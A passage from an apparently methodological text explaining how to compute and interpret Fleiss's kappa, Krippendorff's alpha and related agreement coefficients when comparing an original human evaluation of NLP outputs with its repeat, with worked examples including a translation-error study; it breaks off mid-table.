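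## Computing Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha between studies

Two studies can find errors in the same percentage of definitions and still disagree about which definitions are wrong, so a team has to compare their labels item by item. Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha both do this and correct for the agreement expected by chance. Because they measure agreement between raters, the team first has to turn each study into a single rater.

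### One study, one rater

Belz treats all the labels from one experiment as the work of one rater, however many people produced them. Each item then has one label from the original study and one from the repeat, and the coefficient measures how well the two sets of labels match.

If every evaluator has a separate column, kappa mixes agreement between the studies with agreement within each study. When two people label each item in each study, four of the six pairs of labels per item compare the studies and two compare people within a study. With five evaluators per study, 20 of the 45 pairs lie within a study. A repeat team that trained its evaluators to agree with each other could therefore raise the kappa without coming any closer to the original labels.

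The columns are ready if each item had only one evaluator in each study, even if different people labelled different items. Otherwise, the team has to reduce each item's labels to one per study, by picking one at random or taking the majority label.

Plátek and colleagues and Huidrom and colleagues both chose randomly between the two labels on each item that two people labelled, which discards one label and any sign of how the two people differed. Huidrom and colleagues had a label for invented content that an automatic check had missed. One of their two new evaluators applied it to 38 of 100 cases and the other to none. The column of randomly chosen labels contains it 22 times, which doesn't match either evaluator's labelling.

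The coefficient also depends on the draw, so it is better to repeat the draw many times and report the average. Suppose the original evaluators label an item "error", "error" and "no error", and the new ones label it "error", "no error" and "no error". Four of the nine pairs that compare the studies match, so a random draw gives matching labels with probability 4/9. Averaging over draws therefore takes every label into account.

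Taking the majority vote discards how close the vote was, since three votes to two counts the same as five to none. It also makes the studies agree more often. If each evaluator has a 70 per cent chance of finding an error in a definition, two evaluators will give it the same label 58 per cent of the time. The majority votes of two panels of three will match 66 per cent of the time, and those of two panels of five 73 per cent. A kappa computed from majority votes applies to panels of the size used, and would probably be lower for single evaluators.

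Taking a majority also requires a rule for ties. With two evaluators, every disagreement is a tie, so the rule decides the result, as with the two ways of counting errors in August and colleagues' definitions.

The team should normally reduce the labels in the same way as the original paper. For example, if the original had one evaluator per item and the repeat has three, the team should choose one of the three labels at random, because using the majority label would compare one person with a panel.

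### Ten items by hand

Suppose that two studies have each labelled the same ten definitions:

| | Repeat: error | Repeat: no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: error | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Original: no error | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The studies agree on seven of the ten, so the observed agreement, Aₒ, is 0.70. Some of this would occur even if both studies handed out labels at random. If Aₑ is the agreement expected by chance, kappa is the share of the remaining possible agreement that the studies achieved:

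κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement below chance. Fleiss's and Cohen's versions differ only in how they calculate Aₑ, the agreement expected by chance.

For Fleiss's kappa, we pool the labels of both studies. Of the 20 labels, 9 are "error" and 11 are "no error", which gives shares of 0.45 and 0.55. Two labels drawn independently with these shares match with probability 0.45² + 0.55² = 0.505. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.394.

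For Cohen's kappa, we use each study's own label shares. The share of "error" labels is 50 per cent in the original and 40 per cent in the repeat, so Aₑ is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.400.

Cohen's kappa is never lower than Fleiss's, and the two are equal only when each label appears equally often in both studies. The gap is tiny in this example, where the studies differ by one "error" label, but it is larger when one study is much stricter. If the original finds errors in two definitions and the repeat finds errors in the same two and four others, observed agreement is 0.60, Cohen's kappa is 0.29 and Fleiss's is 0.17. Cohen's chance term accounts for part of the difference in strictness, so that difference lowers the coefficient less.

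Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, argue that the choice between pooled and separate label frequencies depends on what "chance" should mean. Pooling gives the chance of agreement between arbitrary raters, and separate frequencies give the chance of agreement between the particular raters who produced the data. They reject the common claim that pooling works only when the raters have similar label frequencies. Fleiss's version, which pools, is preferable for judging whether an evaluation reproduces, because the team cares about other possible studies as well as these two and wants to detect differences in strictness, among other things.

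Fleiss called his coefficient kappa in 1971, but it generalises an older one, Scott's pi, and is identical to it when there are two studies. A program's "Scott's pi" for two raters is therefore Fleiss's kappa, while an option labelled only "kappa" is probably Cohen's.

For three or more studies, Aₒ is the average agreement over all pairs of studies. An item labelled "error", "error" and "no error" has one matching pair out of three, so it counts as 1/3. Suppose a second repeat gives the ten definitions the same labels as the original. The three pairs of studies agree on 70, 100 and 70 per cent of the items, so Aₒ is 0.80. The pooled shares of the two labels are 14/30 and 16/30, so Aₑ is 0.502 and Fleiss's kappa is 0.598.

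### The coincidence table

Alpha starts from disagreement instead of agreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ the disagreement expected by chance. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works them out from a coincidence table, which counts labels instead of items. Each item enters the table twice, once in each order. A definition that only the original marked as wrong adds one to "error, no error" and one to "no error, error". A definition that both marked as wrong adds two to "error, error". The ten definitions give:

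| | Error | No error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| No error | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Total | 9 | 11 | 20 |

The table is always symmetric, and its row and column totals are the pooled label counts. Six of the 20 entries are off the diagonal, so Dₒ is 0.30. Dₑ is the probability that two labels drawn from the 20 without replacement differ, which is 2 × 9 × 11 / (20 × 19) = 0.521. Alpha is 1 − 0.30 / 0.521 = 0.424.

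The calculation for Fleiss's kappa in effect puts the first label back, so that a label can be paired with itself. This makes chance disagreement slightly smaller, at 1 − 0.505 = 0.495. If N is the total number of labels, alpha's expected disagreement is always N / (N − 1) times kappa's when the data are complete and the labels have no order. The observed disagreement is the same for both. Therefore 1 − α = (1 − κ) × (N − 1) / N, which gives:

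α = κ + (1 − κ) / N

Here, alpha is 0.394 + 0.606 / 20 = 0.424. N is the number of labels, not items, so it is 20 for ten items and two studies. With 100 items and the same kappa, alpha would be 0.397, and with 1,000 items the two would match to three decimals, so the gap matters only in examples as small as this one.

### Missing and ordered labels

Krippendorff's alpha is useful when the data are less tidy, for example when labels are missing, as is common in practice. In one dataset, the answers that one of Huidrom and colleagues' original evaluators gave when repeating the task add up to only 77 of 100 cases.

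With two studies, no coefficient can do much about missing labels, because an item that only one study labelled has no second label to compare. Alpha leaves such items out, and a team would have to remove them before computing kappa. With three or more studies, an item that lacks one label still has at least one pair of labels. Alpha uses every pair and weights it by 1 / (m − 1), where m is the number of labels on the item, so that each label counts once.

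Suppose the second repeat, which matches the original, skipped two of the ten definitions, both of which the other two studies labelled correct. The coincidence table then covers 28 labels, 14 of each kind, and has 3 in each off-diagonal cell. Alpha is 1 − 27 × 3 / (14 × 14) = 0.59. If the team deleted the two incomplete definitions instead, alpha would fall to 0.51, because the deletion would discard two definitions on which the other studies agreed.

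For ordered labels, each disagreement gets a weight that depends on how far apart the labels are. For ratings on a 1-to-5 scale, the weight is usually the squared difference, so a 4 paired with a 5 counts as 1 and a 1 paired with a 5 counts as 16. The weights apply to both Dₒ and Dₑ. Without weights, every mismatch counts as 1, as in the calculation above.

Suppose that the median ratings for ten texts are:

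| Text | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Repeat | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The ratings of four texts differ between the two studies, each by one point. Alpha is 0.52 if we treat the ratings as unordered categories and 0.89 if we weight disagreements by their squared difference. Artstein and Poesio show that, with squared differences, alpha is 1 minus the variance of the ratings within texts divided by their total variance. If one study is stricter by a constant amount, the variance within texts increases and alpha falls, but Pearson's r does not change.

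Squared differences treat the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. Krippendorff's ordinal distance instead depends on how many labels lie between two ratings. It adds up the frequencies of all ratings from one to the other, counting only half the frequency at each end, and squares the sum. In the example above, the five ratings occur 3, 4, 4, 6 and 3 times, so the distance between 4 and 5 is (3 + 1.5)² = 20.25, and the distance between 1 and 5 is (1.5 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 1.5)² = 289. Ordinal alpha for the ten texts is again 0.89. The two versions can differ more. In Krippendorff's own example, with four observers and seven missing labels, alpha is 0.74 if the order of the ratings is ignored, 0.82 with ordinal distances and 0.85 with squared differences. An alpha value is therefore hard to interpret unless the team names the distance.

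### Several labels on one item

Evaluators can sometimes attach several labels to an item, for instance when a claim contains both a wrong name and a wrong number. Alpha then needs a distance between sets of labels. That distance should be smaller for sets that overlap than for sets with no label in common, because a repeat that finds one of two errors partly agrees with the original.

The Jaccard similarity of two label sets is the number of labels they share divided by the number of distinct labels in the two sets combined, and the Jaccard distance is 1 minus that. MASI (measuring agreement on set-valued items) gives partial matches a larger distance. The MASI distance is 1 minus the product of the Jaccard similarity and a factor, which is 1 for identical sets, 2/3 if one set contains the other, 1/3 if the sets overlap but each has a label the other lacks, and 0 if they share nothing. Passonneau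 (2006), in *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation*, illustrates it on units of content that people had identified in summaries.

| Original | Repeat | Jaccard distance | MASI distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| name | name | 0 | 0 |
| name, number | name | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| name, number | name, unsupported | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| name | number | 1 | 1 |

These distances replace the squared difference in the formula and are not squared themselves. Suppose that two studies label ten claims. They agree that four claims have no error, two have a wrong name and one has a wrong number. On two other claims, the original finds both a wrong name and a wrong number, and the repeat finds only the wrong name. On the last claim, the original finds a wrong name and the repeat finds a wrong number. Alpha is 0.58 if partial matches count as full disagreements, 0.66 with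 MASI and 0.70 with Jaccard. Artstein and Poesio warn that alpha for sets is difficult to interpret because several distances are defensible and each gives a different value for the same labels.

Huidrom and colleagues do not name the distance they used for the sources of error, but it appears to give credit for partial matches. When the original evaluators repeated the task on one dataset, 60 per cent of the sets were identical, yet alpha was 0.735. Because alpha corrects for chance, it could hardly exceed the observed agreement of 60 per cent without partial credit.

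Claims with no error can produce two empty label sets, for which the Jaccard formula divides zero by zero. NLTK, a widely used Python library for language processing, has no special case for this. Giving these claims an explicit label "none" solves the problem, since two "none" labels match perfectly. NLTK also rounds the factors in MASI, so its documentation gives a distance of 0.868 for the sets {1, 2, 3, 4} and {3, 4, 5}, while the exact value is 0.867. Very small differences between programs are therefore harmless.

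A team can also compute a separate kappa for each label, based on whether each study applied that label to each claim. This needs no distance function and shows which labels cause the disagreement, but it gives one value per label instead of a single value.

### Spans that evaluators mark themselves

Both coefficients, in the forms above, need a fixed list of units, such as sentences, single words or spans that a program has already highlighted. When evaluators choose what to underline, the two studies have no such list.

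Suppose a sentence has 20 words. The original study marks words 5 to 8 as an error and the repeat marks words 7 to 10. The two spans share two words. Whether the studies agree depends on the measure:

| Measure | What counts as a match | Value |
|---|---|---|
| F1, exact | A span with the same first and last word | 0 |
| F1, any overlap | A span that shares at least one word | 1 |
| F1 on words | A word that both studies marked | 0.50 |
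| Fleiss's kappa on words | A word that both marked or both left unmarked | 0.375 |

F1 is twice the number of matches divided by the total number of spans, or marked words, in the two studies. It is the same whichever study comes first, so neither has to be treated as correct. F1 is not corrected for chance, so if each study marked 80 per cent of the words at random, F1 on words would be about 0.80. When errors are rare, chance matches are also rare, and the lack of correction matters little.

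Kappa can be computed on spans by giving each word a label, with "unmarked" as one of the labels, but the result then depends on how much unmarked text surrounds the spans. If the same two spans were in a text of 200 words instead of 20, kappa would rise from 0.375 to 0.49, while F1 on words would stay at 0.50. Long spans also count for more than short ones. Word labels don't record where one span ends and the next begins, so if one study marks four words as a single error and the other marks the same words as four separate errors, the labels match perfectly.

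Another difficulty is that two evaluators' label sequences can differ in length. This could happen in *A Reproduction Study of an Annotation-based Human Evaluation of MT Outputs* (Popović and Belz, 2021), where evaluators marked words in Croatian machine translations as major or minor errors and could insert a marker where a word was missing. Popović and Belz therefore calculated F1 from the number of each kind of label in a sentence, whatever its position. They acknowledge that this can overstate agreement. In one of their examples, F1 is 83 per cent, although the evaluators gave the same error label to only one word. If the two missing-word markers are included, the labels match at 7 of 13 positions.

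They also used edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. For the same sentence, the edit distance is three, while comparing by position gives six differences, because an insertion shifts the later labels and lets them match labels on other words. Their third measure was alpha on the number of marked words per sentence. This solves the problem of units by using the sentence as the unit, but two people who each mark three words in a sentence count as agreeing perfectly even if they mark different words.

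Popović and Belz used these three measures for agreement within each study. To compare the original with the repeat, they correlated the numbers of marked words per sentence. The correlation was 0.70 for errors that made a text hard to understand and 0.40 when they counted only the minor ones. These correlations have the same limitation, because they do not depend on which words people marked.

#### Alpha for unitizing

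Krippendorff developed versions of alpha for spans that people choose themselves, a process called unitizing. *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua* (Krippendorff, 2014) replaces an earlier simplified version that a French research group had found insensitive to some disagreements. The main coefficient, Uα, compares overlapping spans. For each pair, it adds up the length of the parts that do not overlap and, if the labels differ, the length of the part that does. It then divides the average of these sums by the value expected if the same spans fell anywhere in the text, and subtracts the result from 1.

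There are also three related coefficients, which cover different parts of the text. Krippendorff calculates all four for one example, in which two observers marked nine spans between them:

| Coefficient | What it compares | Share of the text covered | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uα | Position and label of the marked spans | 74% | 0.49 |
| uα | Labels on all text, with "unmarked" as a label | 100% | 0.34 |
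| Binary version of uα | Only whether text is marked | 100% | 0.34 |
| cuα | Labels where both observers marked something | 39% | 0.46 |

A team that writes only "alpha for unitizing" could mean any of these, and each leaves something out. Uα ignores text that neither study marked, so it gives no credit for agreeing that a passage is free of errors. The observed part of uα counts matching lengths and ignores whether they form one span or several. cuα ignores spans that only one study found, so it can be high even if the repeat missed most of the original errors. If the labels are numbers from 1 to 5 and near misses earn partial credit, cuα in the example rises to 0.74, because the observers confused only neighbouring values.

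#### Gamma

The gamma measure first pairs spans in one study with spans in the other so that the total penalty is as low as possible. The penalty for a pair depends on how far apart the spans' boundaries are and whether their labels differ. A span can also be left unpaired, for a fixed penalty. Gamma is 1 minus the ratio of this lowest total to the total expected from random markings.

In the 20-word sentence, the spans start two words apart and end two words apart. The standard formula divides these four words by the spans' combined length of eight and squares the result, which gives 0.25. Leaving a span unpaired counts as a disagreement of 1, so gamma pairs the two spans and records a moderate disagreement, whereas exact F1 gives 0 and overlap F1 gives 1.

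Gamma treats a span as a whole, so one long error and four short ones on the same words do not count as identical. But the result depends on the relative weight of position and label and on the penalty for an unmatched span, so a team has to report these settings. The expected disagreement is estimated from random simulations, so gamma can change slightly from run to run. Mathet, Widlöcher and colleagues offer free software for both gamma and Krippendorff's coefficients in *Inter Coder Agreement Measures*.

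All of these measures still need one set of spans per study. A majority vote rarely works because people seldom underline exactly the same words, and voting word by word can produce a span that nobody marked. It is simpler to choose one evaluator at random for each text and keep all of that person's spans, then repeat the draw and average the results, as with ordinary labels.

### An interval by resampling items

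A coefficient from a small set of items is very uncertain. As with correlations, the team can bootstrap an interval by drawing items with replacement, keeping each item's labels from both studies together, and recalculating the coefficient, including the chance agreement, for each resample. Resampling only the items treats the evaluators as fixed.

For the ten definitions, the interval for Fleiss's kappa runs from −0.25 to 1.00, so ten items are too few to distinguish perfect agreement from chance. With 100 items in the same proportions, the interval would run from about 0.21 to 0.57, and with 1,000 items from about 0.34 to 0.45. If every item in a draw has the same label, the coefficient is undefined. The team should leave such draws out and report how many there were.

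If several items come from the same text, the team should draw whole texts, because the errors in one summary may have a common cause and the words in one span are certainly not labelled independently. Drawing single words would treat a ten-word span as ten separate pieces of evidence and make the interval far too narrow. If the team chose one evaluator's label at random for each item, it should choose again at random in every draw, so that the interval includes the effect of that choice.

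Programs differ in what they resample. An R package documented on R-universe offers both Krippendorff's own bootstrap algorithm for alpha and a non-parametric one. Krippendorff's algorithm resamples the pairs of labels and keeps the expected disagreement fixed. Its interval can therefore differ from the one described here, so a report should name the method used.

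## Reading an agreement coefficient between two studies

A kappa of 0.5 between an original study and its repeat can mean that the repeat failed, or that it matched the original about as closely as anyone could expect. To tell which, a team needs to know how common each label is and how well the evaluators within each study agree.

### When one label is rare

Suppose two evaluations each label 100 definitions, and a second team repeats both. Each repeat agrees with its original on 96 definitions. Half of the labels are "error" in one evaluation, but only 4 per cent are in the other.

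| | Balanced labels | Rare errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both studies: error | 48 | 2 |
| Only the original: error | 2 | 2 |
| Only the repeat: error | 2 | 2 |
| Both studies: no error | 48 | 94 |
| Observed agreement | 96% | 96% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 92.3% |
| Fleiss's kappa | 0.92 | 0.48 |

When errors are rare, two studies that assigned labels at random would still agree on 92.3 per cent of the definitions, nearly always because both answered "no error". Agreement can exceed chance by at most 7.7 percentage points, and in these studies it did so by 3.7. With balanced labels, it exceeded chance by 46 points out of a possible 50.

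For two labels, Fleiss's kappa equals 1 − D / (2p(1 − p)), where D is the share of items on which the studies disagree and p is the pooled share of "error" labels. If D stays at 4 per cent, kappa is 0.92 when p is 50 per cent, 0.78 at 10 per cent, 0.48 at 4 per cent and −0.02 at 2 per cent. At 2 per cent, every error label falls on an item where the studies disagree, so they share no errors.

Rare labels also make kappa unstable. If the repeat had confirmed one more of the original's errors, kappa would rise from 0.48 to 0.65 in the evaluation with rare errors, but only from 0.92 to 0.94 in the balanced one.

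Weighted kappa, which is used for ordered ratings, can also be low when raters mostly agree, if most of the ratings are the same. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two people rated the output of a program that extracts legal reasoning from court judgments. Their ratings for the form of the summaries were identical in 78.6 per cent of cases and never more than one point apart, yet weighted kappa was −0.11 because the great majority of ratings had the same value. On another measure, where the ratings were well spread, weighted kappa was 0.85 or 0.91, depending on the weights.

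### Flaw or correct result

Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990) called the combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox. Gwet (2013), in *The Paradoxes of Agreement Coefficients*, extends the criticism to Scott's pi and Krippendorff's alpha. Gwet argues that a method has failed if it gives a low coefficient to raters who strongly agree.

Krippendorff (2013) defended the low values with a medical example, which Gwet quotes. Two doctors test the same 1,000 people for a rare disease. Each diagnoses one person, but not the same person, so they agree on 998 people. Cohen's kappa is −0.001 and alpha is −0.0005. Krippendorff considers these values correct, because the doctors never agreed that anyone had the disease, and nobody should trust a treatment based on such a test.

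Gwet replies that a test's ability to detect a rare disease is a separate question and needs a different experiment. Gwet also reverses the example: the disease is common, the doctors agree on 998 sick people, and each finds a different person healthy. The coefficients stay just as low. Gwet's arithmetic is right, but it does not refute Krippendorff, because kappa treats both labels alike and the doctors never agree on who is healthy.

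*Do Not Force Agreement* (2016), a reply to Krippendorff, argues that reliability coefficients indicate how far coders agree, and that Krippendorff has arbitrarily redefined the term. Krippendorff wants them to indicate how far one can trust the data to represent something worth analysing. On his view, labels that rarely distinguish one item from another are poor data, however often coders agree on them.

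How to read the coefficient for a repeat evaluation again depends on how the original paper used its labels. In the example with rare errors, the repeat reproduced the 4 per cent error rate exactly but confirmed only two of the four faulty definitions. If the paper relied on the individual labels, a kappa of 0.48 gives a fairer picture than 96 per cent agreement.

Gwet's coefficient, AC1, keeps the general form of kappa but changes the chance term. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters*, this term is supposed to cover only agreement that arises by chance, but kappa estimates it from all the ratings. For two labels, the chance term in AC1 is 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.5 and shrinks as one label becomes rarer. Fleiss's term is 1 minus that amount, so it grows instead. AC1 is 0.92 for the balanced definitions, the same as kappa, and 0.96 for the definitions with rare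 errors. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* also reports that the coefficients are similar when the labels are balanced, and that AC1 stays close to the raw percentage agreement when they are not.

AC1 has a serious weakness for comparing studies that look for errors, because it can fail to distinguish a repeat that confirmed half of the original errors from one that confirmed none. Suppose that the original and the repeat each find four errors in 100 definitions, and two of the errors coincide. The studies agree on 96 definitions, kappa is 0.48 and AC1 is 0.96. If each study instead finds two errors and none coincide, they still agree on 96 definitions and AC1 is still 0.96, but kappa falls to −0.02. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) reports arguments for and against AC1. Konstantinidis and colleagues (2022) recommend it for small samples with skewed labels because it often varied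 less than kappa in their simulations. Vach and Gerke (2023) object that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the model of chance and so measures something else.

Low coefficients can have causes other than rare labels. *Exposía* (2026), a study of how people assess academic writing, found alpha below zero for some rare errors despite high raw agreement, but it traced other low values to groups of raters who differed in strictness and to faults in the scoring instructions. A team should therefore check the label counts before attributing a low coefficient to rare labels.

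### What the thresholds were for

The best-known scale for kappa comes from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. They call agreement poor below 0, slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80 and almost perfect above that. They described these divisions as "clearly arbitrary" but wanted consistent words for discussing one example, in which two neurologists sorted the records of 149 patients from Winnipeg and 69 from New Orleans by how likely multiple sclerosis was. Cohen's kappa is 0.21 for the Winnipeg patients and 0.30 for the New Orleans patients, both "fair" on this scale.

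Krippendorff's thresholds have a more specific purpose, which is to decide whether coded data are reliable enough to analyse. In content analysis, where people code texts so that researchers can draw conclusions from the codes, Krippendorff advises relying on data only if alpha is at least 0.8, drawing tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8, and discarding data below 0.667. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) explain in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* that a threshold is needed because researchers can trust conclusions from coded data only after showing that the data are reliable.

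Neither scale applies directly to a comparison between an original study and its repeat. The same threshold is much harder to reach when one label is rare. With balanced labels, two studies can disagree on 10 items in 100 and still reach 0.8. If errors make up 4 per cent of the labels, they can disagree on only one.

Alpha also depends on whether one compares single ratings or averages. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, twice collected 13 similarity ratings for each of 353 word pairs. Alpha between the two rounds was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for the means of 13 ratings. By Krippendorff's rule, one should discard the single ratings and rely on the means, although both come from the same people doing the same task.

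The thresholds also don't account for how difficult the judgment is. If two evaluators in the original study agree with each other at only 0.5, even a perfect repeat will agree with the original at about 0.5. The repeat is as good as it could be, but the labels may still be too unreliable for some uses. According to *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, what counts as good agreement depends on the use of the assessment.

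Someone who wants to use the labels as data can still apply Krippendorff's thresholds to a coefficient between studies. That coefficient may even be better evidence than agreement within one study. Krippendorff warns in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti* that coders who know each other, discuss the instructions or receive undocumented training agree more than outsiders with the same instructions would. New evaluators in another laboratory do not share that background with the original ones.

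The label for a level of agreement also depends on the coefficient and the scale. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, two raters' diagnoses of one personality disorder gave a kappa of 0.565, which is "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale, and an AC1 of 0.757, which is "substantial" on the same scale. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against applying that scale to AC1.

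### Translation errors in Zurich, Bielefeld and Munich

Plátek, Lango and Dušek's repeat of Vamvas and Sennrich's evaluation shows how much the interpretation of an agreement coefficient can matter. Vamvas and Sennrich's program deletes phrases from a sentence and checks whether the sentence's machine translation then becomes more probable. If it does, the translation probably leaves that phrase out, an error called undertranslation. The reverse check finds overtranslation, where the translation contains words the original does not support.

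The original evaluators were two linguists in Zurich, who each judged about 700 examples. For each highlighted phrase, they decided whether the translation was correct and then chose a reason from a list. The reason was either the type of error or, if they found none, a guess at why the program had raised a false alarm.

Plátek and colleagues repeated the English-to-German part with the same outputs, instructions and interface. They hired two students in Germany. Both were native German speakers with good English, and one studied public health rather than language processing. The software behind the original interface had changed so much that they could run the interface only because the original researchers had kept a working copy.

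They reduced each study to one label per phrase before calculating alpha, as in the previous section.

| Highlighted phrases | Errors, original | Errors, repeat | Identical labels | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtranslation | 7.4% | 6.8% | 95.6% | 0.70 |
| Undertranslation | 39.4% | 22.1% | 72.7% | 0.38 |
| Both together | 22.8% | 14.1% | 84.8% | 0.51 |

Overtranslation has the higher alpha even though its errors are rare. The published figures imply chance agreement of about 85 per cent for overtranslation and 56 per cent for undertranslation. If the overtranslation labels had been as evenly mixed as the undertranslation labels, the same 95.6 per cent observed agreement would have given an alpha of about 0.90.

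From the counts, we can also estimate that the repeat confirmed about 32 of the 49 original overtranslation errors and about 104 of the 240 original undertranslation errors. The new evaluators marked 135 undertranslation errors, most of which were already in the original set, so they differed mainly in being more reluctant to call an omission an error. Even if all 135 had been among the original 240, alpha would have been only about 0.60.

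Most of that reluctance concerns omissions of trivial information. The original evaluators marked 107 phrases as errors because the translation left out something redundant, and the new evaluators marked only 7. This difference of 100 accounts for nearly all of the overall drop of 105 errors. The new evaluators also accepted 103 translations while noting that trivial information was involved, compared with 25 in the original study. Both groups may often have noticed the same omission and disagreed about whether it counted as an error.

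Agreement on the detailed reasons was much lower, with 43.7 per cent of the answers identical and an alpha of 0.27. The new evaluators chose "unknown reason" for correct translations about four times as often as the original evaluators did. Plátek and colleagues conclude that questions with very few possible answers, especially yes-or-no questions, may be easier to replicate.

### Within-study agreement as a ceiling

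An alpha of 0.27 between the two studies looks like a failure by any of the thresholds, but the evaluators within each study hardly agreed on the reasons either. *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) introduces a way to account for low agreement within each study when measuring agreement between them.

Cross-kappa compares every label from one study with every label on the same item from the other study, and ignores pairs of labels from the same study. It has the same form as alpha, except that it keeps the two studies' label frequencies separate. If each study has one label per item, cross-kappa equals Cohen's kappa.

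Cross-kappa measures how well raters from different studies agree, which is not the same as how similar the studies are. If the evaluators of one study often disagree among themselves, new evaluators can't agree with all of them. To correct for this, Wong and colleagues borrow Spearman's 1904 formula for correlations between noisy measurements:

normalised cross-kappa = cross-kappa / √(agreement within study 1 × agreement within study 2)

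The square root is the ceiling, the cross-kappa expected if the two studies differed only by ordinary variation between evaluators. For example, if agreement within each study is 0.5, the ceiling is 0.5. A cross-kappa of 0.5 then gives a normalised value of 1, and a cross-kappa of 0.25 gives 0.5.

Wong and colleagues tested this on four million judgments of facial expressions. Raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur labelled the same videos using the same platform and forms.

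| Label and cities | Agreement within each city | Cross-kappa | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.51 and 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment, Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 and 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

On awe, agreement between raters in the two cities is only 0.08, but agreement within each city is little higher. On contentment, there is fair agreement within each city but none between them. Someone who saw only the figure for Mexico City would have no reason to suspect that its labels don't match Kuala Lumpur's.

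The ceiling can also vary greatly with the choice of raters. For contemplation, agreement among raters was 0.05 in Mexico City, 0.12 in Budapest and 0.75 in Kuala Lumpur, although only the raters differed. An interval computed by resampling items does not include this variation.

Normalising is risky when agreement within the studies is low, because dividing by a small number magnifies errors in the estimates. If agreement within both cities had been 0.09 instead of 0.12, the normalised value for awe would have been about 0.9 instead of 0.69. Wong and colleagues note that their measures still lack a well-studied method for confidence intervals, and that the effect of very rare labels needs further analysis. A normalised value near 1 also doesn't make the labels useful, since both studies may be equally noisy.

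The ceiling must be calculated for the same unit as the comparison. If a team compares the majority votes of two panels, agreement between single evaluators gives too low a ceiling, because majority votes are more stable than individual answers. For averaged ratings, the team can calculate the ceiling from agreement between individuals, but Wong and Paritosh know of no such formula for majority votes.

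### The ceiling for the translation errors

Plátek and colleagues kept one label per phrase from each study, so agreement between single evaluators is the right kind of ceiling for agreement between the studies. They calculated this evaluator agreement with Cohen's kappa, using the phrases that both evaluators in a study had labelled.

| | Kappa within the original | Kappa within the repeat | Alpha between studies | Alpha divided by the ceiling |
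|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or incorrect | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Detailed reason | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.96 |

Evaluators from different studies agreed almost as well as evaluators from the same study. For the detailed reasons, a repeat could hardly have reached agreement above 0.27. The low agreement comes from the task, so repeating the original more faithfully would probably not have helped much.

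The ratios are approximate because they combine different coefficients and different sets of phrases. The kappas come from the 466 phrases that both original evaluators labelled and the 471 that both new evaluators labelled, while alpha covers all the phrases. Alpha is also lower than Cohen's kappa when evaluators differ in strictness. The coefficients for "correct or incorrect" mix overtranslation and undertranslation errors. The studies agreed much better on overtranslation than on undertranslation, but without separate kappas we can't tell whether agreement on undertranslation alone also came close to its ceiling.

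Even a ratio of 0.90 is compatible with a large change in the scores, such as the fall from 39 to 22 per cent in confirmed undertranslation errors. If evaluators err in both directions, disagreements over single phrases largely cancel out in a percentage calculated from about 600 phrases, but differences in what counts as an error, such as how to treat trivial omissions, do not. The normalised coefficient therefore can't replace a comparison of the scores.

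### The same evaluators and new ones

Another way to estimate how much agreement to expect is to have the original evaluators repeat their own work. Krippendorff notes that individual inconsistency and differences between people both reduce agreement between coders, so one would expect new evaluators to match the original labels less well than the original evaluators do.

Huidrom and colleagues measured both for the program that checks generated texts against data. Its builders, Dušek and Kasner, had judged 100 cases from E2E, a collection of short restaurant descriptions, and 100 from WebNLG, a collection of sentences about facts such as a country's capital. They later labelled all the cases again in a new order, and two new evaluators labelled them too. Dušek and Kasner had never written down their instructions, so Huidrom and colleagues wrote some for the repeats.

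The next table compares both repeats with the original labels. It gives Fleiss's kappa for which label was right and Krippendorff's alpha for the sources of error, with the share of identical answers in brackets.

| | Original evaluators again | New evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| E2E, which label was right | 0.68 (81%) | 0.68 (81%) |
| WebNLG, which label was right | 0.14 (50%) | 0.53 (73%) |
| E2E, sources of error | 0.74 (60%) | 0.35 (15%) |
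| WebNLG, sources of error | 0.21 (21%) | 0.11 (7%) |

For E2E, the new evaluators matched the original decisions as well as Dušek and Kasner matched their own. They matched the original sources of error much less well, as one would expect if the categories depended on an understanding that only the original evaluators shared. Their counts were close to the original for the three categories tied to particular fields, such as the price range, and less close for the three general ones.

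The result for WebNLG contradicts the expectation that people agree best with themselves. The counts are surprising too:

| WebNLG, 100 cases | Original | Original evaluators again | New evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference right | 51 | 38 | 59 |
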